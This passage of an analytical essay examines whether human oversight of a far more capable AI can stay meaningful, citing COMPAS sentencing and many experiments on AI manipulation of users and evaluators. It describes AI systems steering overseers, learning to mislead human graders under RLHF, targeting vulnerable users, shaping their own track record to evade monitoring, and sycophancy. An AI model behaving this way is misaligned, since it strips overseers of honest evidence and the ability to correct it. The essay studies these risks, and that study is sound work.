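COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend, shows that an opaque system can cause serious trouble without being smarter than people. Rost cites research in which it predicted no better than untrained volunteers given very little information. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, though he pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Northpointe,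 the tool's developer, kept its method secret, and an expert witness testified that the court did not know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the tool. Judges may not use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report that includes a score must carry written warnings. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them.

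Rost thinks Estlund's distinction applies here, since the tool may advise but not decide. Rost thinks the distinction can hold when the gap is modest, because judges can still reach their own view. But the case casts some doubt on that too. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" was a significant problem, and that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), the warnings are unlikely to achieve much, because they do not tell judges how far to discount a score and judges cannot work it out for themselves. A high score may also lead a judge to give a longer sentence without realising it, an effect known as anchoring.

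The trial judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. That may well have been true, but people often fail to notice this kind of influence on themselves. The engineer in version B could just as sincerely say that the late hour made no difference to her. People can lose track of what shaped a decision even when nobody is trying to steer it, and nothing in the judgment suggests that Northpointe designed the tool to push judges towards longer sentences.

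Rost says that the court could not compel Northpointe to reveal its method, but the court did not rule on that. It held that Loomis had enough information because he could check the answers about his criminal record and argue against the scores. A state could remove this kind of opacity by refusing to use secret tools, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests.

A better tool would create a different problem, because correct rejections would be too rare to show whether anyone was checking. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about one case in ten, and disagreement like that is a useful sign that staff are still exercising judgement. Suppose instead that a system makes 1,000 proposals and only one is bad. An overseer who rejected one in ten would be wrong at least 99 times, and her employer would soon ask her to stop. If she never rejected any,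 her record would look the same whether she was checking carefully or not at all.

### Three checks and one shared weakness

Central banks show that a modest gap in expertise need not undermine accountability. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many democracies leave interest rates to independent experts whose models few legislators could build. Rost, following Mark Bovens, divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. Central banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their leaders testify to the legislature, and politicians control appointments. Legislators with a few staff economists can also see whether inflation is on target. If the minutes are evasive, politicians can still hold the bank accountable through hearings and appointments.

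Rost argues that published reasoning, testimony, and the threat of replacing the system would all weaken together under a radical gap in capability, because each needs overseers who can evaluate what they are told. Published reasoning and testimony are of little use to people who can't follow them, and the threat means little if nobody knows when to carry it out.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three checks misses 30 of every 100 serious mistakes. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss the same mistake only about 3 times in 100 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If all three depend on the same weak judgement and miss the same mistakes, 30 in 100 will get through, and the three checks will protect the city no better than one would.

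Rost makes a similar claim about government as a whole. Public reason requires citizens who can comprehend a decision, accountability requires overseers who can evaluate it, and non-domination requires people who can contest it. An institution can fail one of these requirements and meet the others when those who govern and those they govern have comparable minds, but it tends to fail all three when they don't.

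The claim seems weakest for sanctions. Switching off a machine takes no special insight, and Rost accepts that sanctions are the most tractable of the three, provided the system can't get around them. The city could switch the system off at random for a few weeks each year and see how the plant ran without it, which would give the city some evidence about the system that didn't come from the system itself.

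Another possible objection is that Rost's framework was bound to fail an AI defined as beyond human understanding, because it draws on theories that require people to understand those who govern them. Rost replies that the framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions. It passes central banks on accountability, for example, but faults algorithmic sentencing. Yet a test could sort human institutions sensibly and still rule out every superhuman one by definition. Rost's better reply is that the failure reveals something about the theories, which may need a new account of justification or control for cases their authors never had to consider.

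### A record the system can shape

If people can't follow a system's reasoning, they could judge it by its record instead, as Raz's theory allows. But Rost warns that a much more capable system can foresee and shape the measures people will use.

Suppose the city tests its water at noon and midnight and rewards the system for clear samples. The system could learn to schedule its riskiest work for three in the morning. It could also propose only easy changes for a year, build up a perfect record and then ask for something dangerous. Every sample would be genuine and every message to the engineer could be fair. The manipulation would be in the evidence she uses to decide how far to trust the system, so she would not find it by reading tonight's request carefully. As with version B, this could happen without anyone intending it.

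Testing at random hours would defeat the first trick. But Rost describes a deeper regress. People need good measures of what they care about to judge a system by its results. They may need the abilities they lack to check those measures, and the system may understand how the measures relate to the goal better than anyone. This seems exaggerated for drinking water, since a laboratory can test for bacteria and hospitals can count the sick. It is more convincing for goals that are disputed or slow to show results, such as a healthy economy or a stable peace.

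A flattering record can also gradually increase the system's power. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI perform well in one domain and hand it another, and then another. Each transfer is properly authorised, but people end up with little left to govern. If the system arranged the record that persuaded the legislatures, the objection to engineered approval applies to every transfer.

### Patients, trustees and rival machines

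Consent can be valid despite a large gap in ability. A patient with a blocked artery can't judge her surgeon's technique, but she can understand broadly what he will do, what it might achieve, what could go wrong and what her alternatives are. She is also the best judge of which risks are worth taking with her own life.

The patient can reasonably trust the surgeon partly because other people can judge him. Another surgeon can give a second opinion, and a medical board can investigate a run of deaths. No human could do the same for an AI that far exceeded every expert. The engineer's role also differs from the patient's, because the city employs her partly to catch mistakes, while the patient only has to decide what she will accept. The engineer's approval could be as valid as the patient's and still leave that part of her job undone.

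Another model is fiduciary duty, which binds trustees, lawyers and other experts to act in the interests of people who depend on them and, like the doctrine of undue influence, puts the burden on the stronger party. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent bases the state's own authority on such a duty rather than on consent. Rost considers this theory the most favorable to an AI in government but also the most undermined by a capability gap, because the beneficiary must be able to assess the fiduciary's performance and end the relationship. Requiring the beneficiary to make the assessment seems too strict. A trust's beneficiary may be a small child, and a court or an auditor can assess the trustee for her, but somebody has to be able to tell whether the trustee has kept the duty.

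People can also check many results without following the reasoning behind them, as with the sudoku. Rost suggests confining a superior AI to domains where this is possible. But risk estimates are harder to check. The system in version B estimates the chance of a breach at one night in 100. If the true figure were one in 20, the plant would still have about a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30 such nights without a breach. The results also arrive after the engineer has approved the change, so they can support only her later approvals.

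Several AI systems could also check one another. Rost's case involves only one AI, but Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need several with different objectives. A second system could tell the engineer that the forecast is in the attachment and that the first system tends to write when she is tired. She could understand that warning even if she couldn't have discovered the pattern herself.

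The second system helps only if it is independent of the first. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes a liberal state as depending on officials with different perspectives and incentives who argue over decisions. Two copies of one model may have the same blind spots, and then the arithmetic of the three checks applies to them as well. Both might also learn that the engineer's approval earns a reward. If they disagree, she has to decide which to believe, and the less honest system may persuade her.

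All these protections rely on someone who can judge independently, but that person need not be as capable as the system. The city needs an auditor who can find out whether the water is clean, whether the summary left out the rain and whether requests cluster at the end of shifts, even if that auditor could not have devised the schedule. How well a weaker checker can detect more subtle manipulation is a separate, largely empirical question.

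### A gap in ability, with and without an aim to steer

Suppose two systems are both far more capable than the engineer. The first sends her the fairest summaries it can and has no stake in her answer. She can't tell safe proposals from unsafe ones, so she approves 90 per cent of each. The second steers her towards a yes, and she approves 95 per cent of each. If 80 per cent of proposals are safe, a change she has approved is 80 per cent likely to be safe under either system. Her approval therefore provides no evidence of safety, and the capability gap alone is enough to cause this, even without manipulation.

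The two approvals differ as permission, however. With the honest system, she knows which filter will stop and for how long, and she knows that she is taking the risk estimate on trust. She decides whether to trust it, and the system will accept a refusal. The other system aims to get a yes, and that aim has determined her answer. The capability gap destroys the value of both approvals as evidence, but only the second also loses its power to authorise, because the system aimed to steer her. The gap also makes steering more effective and harder to detect. A clumsy system with the same aim would be more like a pushy salesman, whose tactics an experienced engineer can usually recognise.

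The gap in capability can sometimes invalidate permission by itself. The engineer understands "rest filter three overnight" even if the reasons for it are beyond her. If the system instead asked her to approve 4,000 valve settings whose combined effect no human could grasp, she would not know what she was permitting, and her approval would be invalid even if the system were honest. An honest system could sometimes avoid this by describing the effects that matter to her and proposing only changes it can describe that way.

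Pettit's objection concerns the arrangement as a whole, so it would remain even if every approval were valid. The people who drink the water would still live under a power they could not effectively control. This is why Rost can find failures of legitimacy in an AI that is trying to do its job. But a city could have good reason to object to the arrangement without concluding that the engineer's approval of a particular filter change was invalid.

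The engineer still has to work out which of the two systems she is dealing with. In version C she could have found out from a log. But a log of a far more capable system's reasoning might be as hard to understand as the system itself, and she might need another system to summarise it.

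## Experiments on whether people notice being steered

The engineer cannot tell from her screen whether a system is informing or steering her, but researchers can build both kinds of system and compare how people respond. In several experiments since 2024, an AI system changed what many participants believed or chose, and few of them reported anything wrong. Most participants were paid volunteers recruited online who had little at stake, so the results are a better guide to how steering works than to how often it would succeed at a water plant.

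### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on how to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

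These instructions had two versions. The "explicit" version told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The "non-explicit" version gave it the same covert goal but told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side had switched by the end.

| Subject | Read the cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to use manipulative tactics |
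|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Some people also acted differently after talking to Gemini. In the finance studies, about 60 per cent of those who talked to it staked a small bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the cards. About 40 per cent of those who discussed a policy with Gemini were willing to sign a petition on it, compared with 34 per cent of card readers. But the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance, and in the health studies Gemini had no clear effect on what people did. Results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to another.

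The studies compare one-sided conversations with one-sided cards, and nobody talked to a version of Gemini that was trying to give balanced information. These figures therefore do not show that manipulation changed anyone's mind. Someone who switched funds after Gemini answered a question about risk may have switched for a good reason. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have worked so well in finance because they let people explore the technical details in more depth.

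Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations with the two versions of Gemini. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies under the explicit instructions and in 8.8 per cent under the others. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on their sources of information. Those correlations are tentative, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for how many they tested, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

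An auditor who counted suspicious phrases would therefore learn little about how much a system had steered anyone. The count would miss the message in version B, because its framing and timing are not among the eight tactics.

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants what they thought of Gemini, but not whether they had noticed any steering. In the policy studies, participants rated it about 3.6 out of 5 on average for offering a "balanced and objective perspective", although it had argued for one side throughout. In the health studies, where it changed the fewest minds, the average was about 2.6.

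### A hidden aim is enough

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included the fair conversation that the DeepMind studies lacked. Its 233 participants considered imaginary problems about either money or emotions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI agent for at least ten turns.

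All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. One agent simply tried to help. Another's instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation techniques.

In the money problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the second agent and 60 per cent with the third. For the helpful agent, the results section gives 28 per cent, but the abstract gives 36. In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent and 13 per cent with the helpful one. The experimenters had designed these options to be bad for the person in the story, so better reasons from the manipulative agents can't easily explain the difference.

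The list of techniques made almost no difference to these rates, so a capable model evidently doesn't need one to sway people. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. This is slightly too strong, since the second agent was also told to consider each person's personality and vulnerabilities before it replied.

The techniques did make people more suspicious. In the money problems, 13 per cent of participants who interacted with the second agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one, as did 29 per cent of those who interacted with the third. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent did so with either agent. Between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. A system rewarded for its success rate could drop the recognisable techniques with little loss of success, which would leave less evidence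 for an auditor to find.

### Warnings from an AI watchdog

Counting unprompted remarks probably misses people who were suspicious but kept quiet. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) let people flag manipulation as it happened. They recruited 150 people in the United States to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. At ten of its 28 turns, the chatbot had instructions to use one of five tricks. These were flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human memories, introducing a topic nobody had raised and encouraging something harmful. For example, it described one hotel warmly and at length and gave another a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had worse ratings. Participants could check the ratings through a link and flag any message they thought contained a trick.

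The experimenters divided the participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tricks beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a trick. For the other two, an animated dog sat beside the chat and barked when a separate AI model detected a trick. The warning named the type of trick and asked the participant to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, and the other had to write a reply before continuing.

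| Help given | Steered suggestions followed | Scripted tricks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged no tricks, and the differences in flagging between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steered suggestions. Half of the participants who got no help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning. Yet the warned group flagged hardly any more tricks than the others and did not report more manipulation when asked afterwards.

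So people became better at resisting the chatbot but no better at saying what was wrong with it. This may be partly because clicking the flag took effort and earned nothing, and someone who had just been warned about a message might have seen no reason to report it again. But people can also reject bad advice without forming any view of the adviser. A warning might lead someone to look up the two hotels and choose the better one without wondering why the chatbot had praised the other.

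Under the philosophical argument about consent, that person's own judgement settled the choice, even though she never identified the trick. So an overseer can defeat manipulation without detecting it, and her reports are a poor measure of whether it is happening. If the engineer reports nothing for a year, the system may have been honest, may have steered her every week, or may have tried to steer her and failed.

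The warnings may also have made people warier of suggestions in general. The detector was imperfect, and people who could dismiss its warnings got about 13 each, roughly four of them at turns with no scripted trick. The main result counts only suggestions that came with a trick, so it doesn't show whether people also turned down more good advice. If the engineer refuses safe changes as often as unsafe ones, her approval is no evidence that a change is safe.

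Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that groups of 30 are too small to reveal modest effects, so the briefings may well have helped a little. It is also too early to conclude that making people write a reply does harm, because the two groups with warnings did not differ reliably.

### People who notice and are steered anyway

People can also notice steering and still be influenced by it, as an earlier experiment showed. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two products in an imaginary purchase after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant favoured one product and was instructed not to lie. About 61 per cent of participants noticed the steering. Even so, the researchers estimated that about 36 per cent of participants would have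 chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who had noticed.

This complicates the idea, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum share, that people can take an influence into account once they notice it. People can try, but they may not know how much to correct for it. Judges have the same problem with COMPAS scores. An engineer who suspected the system of downplaying the rain would still have to guess how much to expect.

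*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger shopping experiment with real books and newer models. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, or zero for participants who noticed no bias.

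| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

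Only 22.3 per cent of the people a model tried to persuade said they noticed any bias, falling to 14.6 per cent when the model hid its intent. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting.

The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were on average no better than the others, which makes this result easier to interpret than the DeepMind one. If persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book, about 34 of the 61 people in every 100 who chose one did so because of the persuasion, and the other 27 would have chosen one anyway. No one can tell from a single choice which group a person belongs to, just as no one can tell from a single approval whether the engineer would also have approved after a fair message.

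The methods were also closer to version B than to a sales pitch. The models rarely made outright false claims. The two tactics most strongly associated with success were raising doubts about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A reader who checked each statement about the sponsored book might have found nothing wrong, because much of the steering came from how little the model said about the alternatives.

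The share of people who chose sponsored books was less than six percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but did not connect it with the way the model was arguing. A label shows that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the lukewarm description of the next book is part of the promotion.

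The experiment also included something like Bernard Williams's test of whether people stand by a judgement once they learn how they came to make it. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the system had been doing. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book at first. Among people whom a model had tried to persuade, the figure fell by only about five percentage points on the second choice. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But participants could not swap their book for a different one. Someone might prefer the book to a dollar and still wish the model had described the others fairly, so the result shows only that most who kept the book did not regret their choice enough to give it up.

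### Explaining the manipulation as it happens

If labels fail because they do not expose the argument, a fuller explanation might work better. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 Americans who wanted to chat with an AI for advice. Each participant picked a topic they had no firm opinion on. A Gemini model then tried to lead them to a harmful belief without revealing that aim. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, the model might nudge them towards risky decisions.

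Of the 488 participants, 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those with it moved 3.3. People with DISARM also rated the model's advice as more biased, at 5.6 out of 7 against 4.3. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their opinions, so the engineer's confidence in an approval would be weak evidence of whether someone had steered her to it.

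Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM and found that 40.5 per cent showed no resistance, while only 4.6 per cent challenged the model's motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, although this may be because people who were already hard to persuade argued more.

DISARM seems to have done better than the "Sponsored" labels, but the two experiments differed in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive. Smith and colleagues tested the whole interface at once, so they cannot say which part helped. No participant used it with an honest model. Some of the protection may have come from general distrust, which would have made people reject good advice too.

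The main obstacle to using DISARM at a water plant is that it relied on the model's own record of its tactics and did not have to detect them. Before writing each reply, the model recorded which tactic it planned to use and why, and DISARM displayed that record, much like the log in version A. A system that had learned to manipulate without anyone intending it might have no such plan to display. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text of the conversation alone. They gave up on this approach after comparing an AI classifier's labels for 100 replies with those of two of the researchers. The classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

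### When people grade the machine

Much of an overseer's job is checking an AI system's work, which shoppers and advice-seekers don't do. Some of the most relevant evidence on whether overseers notice being steered comes from model training. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models that answered questions or wrote computer programs. Some training runs rewarded the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Others used an imperfect reward that the model could also earn with incorrect work. The imperfect reward taught the model to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong, so the evaluators approved more wrong answers.

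In the other training runs, models trained purely on correctness got more answers right, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, which was less expected. In question answering, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing explanations often left evaluators unsure. Their approval depended on persuasiveness as well as correctness. An overseer can therefore reject a good proposal because it is badly explained as easily as approve a bad one because it is well presented. This makes approval weaker evidence that a proposal is good, even if no system is trying to manipulate anyone.

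Training can also teach a model whom to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would then have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence of what training can produce than of how people would react. But it suggests that a system could learn to steer tired engineers while treating alert ones fairly.

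Researchers who study AI conversations have also had to judge manipulation, and they did better when it was more blatant. In the watchdog experiment, the two lead authors read a sample of the chatbot's messages without knowing which ones contained a scripted trick. Each found 45 of the 51 tricks, while the participants without help had flagged fewer than one in 25. The authors had designed the tricks, many of which were crude, and looking for them was their only task. Still, the result is a good reason to have someone outside the conversation read the transcripts, such as a colleague who isn't running the plant and may notice what the engineer misses at the end of a shift.

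Outside readers are less reliable on subtler cases. When Smith and colleagues labelled their 100 replies, the two researchers agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on the same scale. The DeepMind team consulted university professors who study manipulation and influence. On clear examples, the AI judge matched the professors' labels about 95 per cent of the time. On a small set of difficult ones, the professors' agreement with the AI judge was 0.15 on a similar scale, and their agreement with ordinary readers was slightly below zero. At that level, different experts could reach different verdicts on the same message. The philosophers' disagreement about what counts as manipulation evidently matters in practice, because a plant that hired an expert reviewer would partly be choosing whose definition to apply.

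These readers classified text after the event and did not have to decide whether an action should go ahead. Their task takes some of the same skills as oversight but leaves out the deadline and the responsibility.

### From paid participants to an overseer at work

It is unclear whether a professional overseer would do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. The engineer knows far more about filters than most people know about investment funds. She is also responsible for what happens to the water, whereas the participants planning a trip to Paris never had to take it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that the lack of real consequences may have made people less careful. Sabour's experiment also used imaginary money and quarrels.

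On the other hand, participants in the steering experiments met a system once, usually for less than an hour. The engineer works with hers every day, which gives it far more time to learn what works on her and to gain her trust. In the watchdog experiment, participants with more trust in AI followed more of the steered suggestions and reported less manipulation. The researchers measured trust only afterwards, so they can't tell whether it was a cause or an effect. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could either strengthen persuasion or make people more sceptical.

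The experimenters also knew things that no overseer knows. They had written the hidden instructions and set the right answer in advance, so they could count choosing the worse hotel as a mistake. The engineer doesn't have a right answer to check against, so if she approves a change and nothing goes wrong, she can't tell whether she judged well or was lucky.

Manipulation was also common in the experiments, which makes detectors look more useful than they might be at work. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, the watchdog caught about 87 per cent of the scripted tricks and gave a false alarm on about 23 per cent of the other messages. If it had the same error rates at the plant, and only 10 messages in 1,000 there were manipulative, it would catch about 9 of them and give about 224 false alarms, so only about one warning in 27 would be right. Some of the apparent false alarms in the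 experiment may have been correct, because the chatbot occasionally used an unscripted trick, but this was too rare to change the result much. An engineer who received so many false warnings would probably soon dismiss them all.

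## Evidence from AI systems in use

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which of an AI system's messages are manipulative, so the evidence consists mostly of problems that someone happened to find. But this evidence covers far more people than any laboratory could recruit, and they are pursuing their own goals.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

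OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what went wrong. During training, several "reward signals" score the model's answers, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

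Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these reports against the favourable results and launched the update anyway, a decision it now considers wrong.

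The user trial was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. If people reward flattery in the ratings used to train a model, a flattering model will also do well in a trial based on user ratings. The city would make the same mistake if it trained its scheduling system on the engineer's approvals and then cited her approval rate as proof that the training had worked.

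OpenAI did not publish the ratings, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, users' approval counted in favour of a model that was worse by OpenAI's own standards. The flattery is best described as a side effect of seeking approval. OpenAI did not intend it, and nothing in its account suggests that the model was steering people towards a particular decision. Klenk's definition of manipulation requires only that an influencer disregard the target's reasons, so the flattery might still qualify. It was crude enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within two days, partly from users' feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the trial results look good.

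### Conversations that people rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. They looked for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether any harm followed. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

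| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a government plot against them, or a user might let it make decisions in most parts of their life. These cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

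Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018 per cent). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on judgements that were not theirs. This drop is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings.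 Most of them never expressed regret, so their approval shows only that they were satisfied.

Anthropic says that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask Claude what to do and usually accept the answer. The company has an interest in that interpretation, and people can be manipulated even when they ask for a verdict. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may want the truth but get flattery. However, the study does not show Claude pursuing an aim of its own. Most of its findings look like a side effect of pleasing people, combined with their willingness to let Claude judge for them.

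A further test suggests that training on approval does not necessarily make this worse. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They then selected answers with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer and supplies a reward in training. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. The preference model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why its scores did not show the bias found in users' raw ratings.

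The study provides little evidence about overseers. Its first step screened out purely technical conversations, so a message about filters and electricity might never have reached the main analysis. It also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a system that taught an engineer over two years to value a lean plant.

### AI accounts in a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling the forum's members. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model picked one to post. Some replies drew only on the post itself. Others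 also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

The researchers left out posts that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the sample to 478. The personalised replies received a delta 18 per cent of the time, the replies based on the post alone 17 per cent, and those in the forum's own style 9 per cent. Profiling seems to have added little, since the first two figures are too close to tell apart. Human comments received a delta about 3 per cent of the time, but the comparison is rough because the researchers filtered which posts the AI could answer and then excluded more than half of those. A delta also records only what someone wrote in a thread, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

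The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the announcement in which the forum's moderators revealed the experiment. They reported that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was deception, and it would count as manipulation under most theories that define manipulation as trickery. But the draft doesn't separate the deltas won by invented experiences from those won by good arguments, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds because of the deception. The case shows that people can use AI to manipulate a real community. Because the researchers reviewed every comment, it isn't evidence that an AI system would do so without human help.

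According to the draft, forum users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The moderators found out only because the researchers wrote to them. Some users may still have suspected an account and kept quiet, since the moderators later had to assure members that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, though the moderators don't say how those accounts were identified.

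The moderators asked the university to apologise and help stop publication. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, but the university called the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit then threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the results would not be published. The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

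The forum banned undisclosed AI, so when members asked strangers to change their minds, they were agreeing to argue with people. A defender of the experiment therefore could not cite those requests as consent to persuasion by undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, but that is at best a reason for proceeding without consent.

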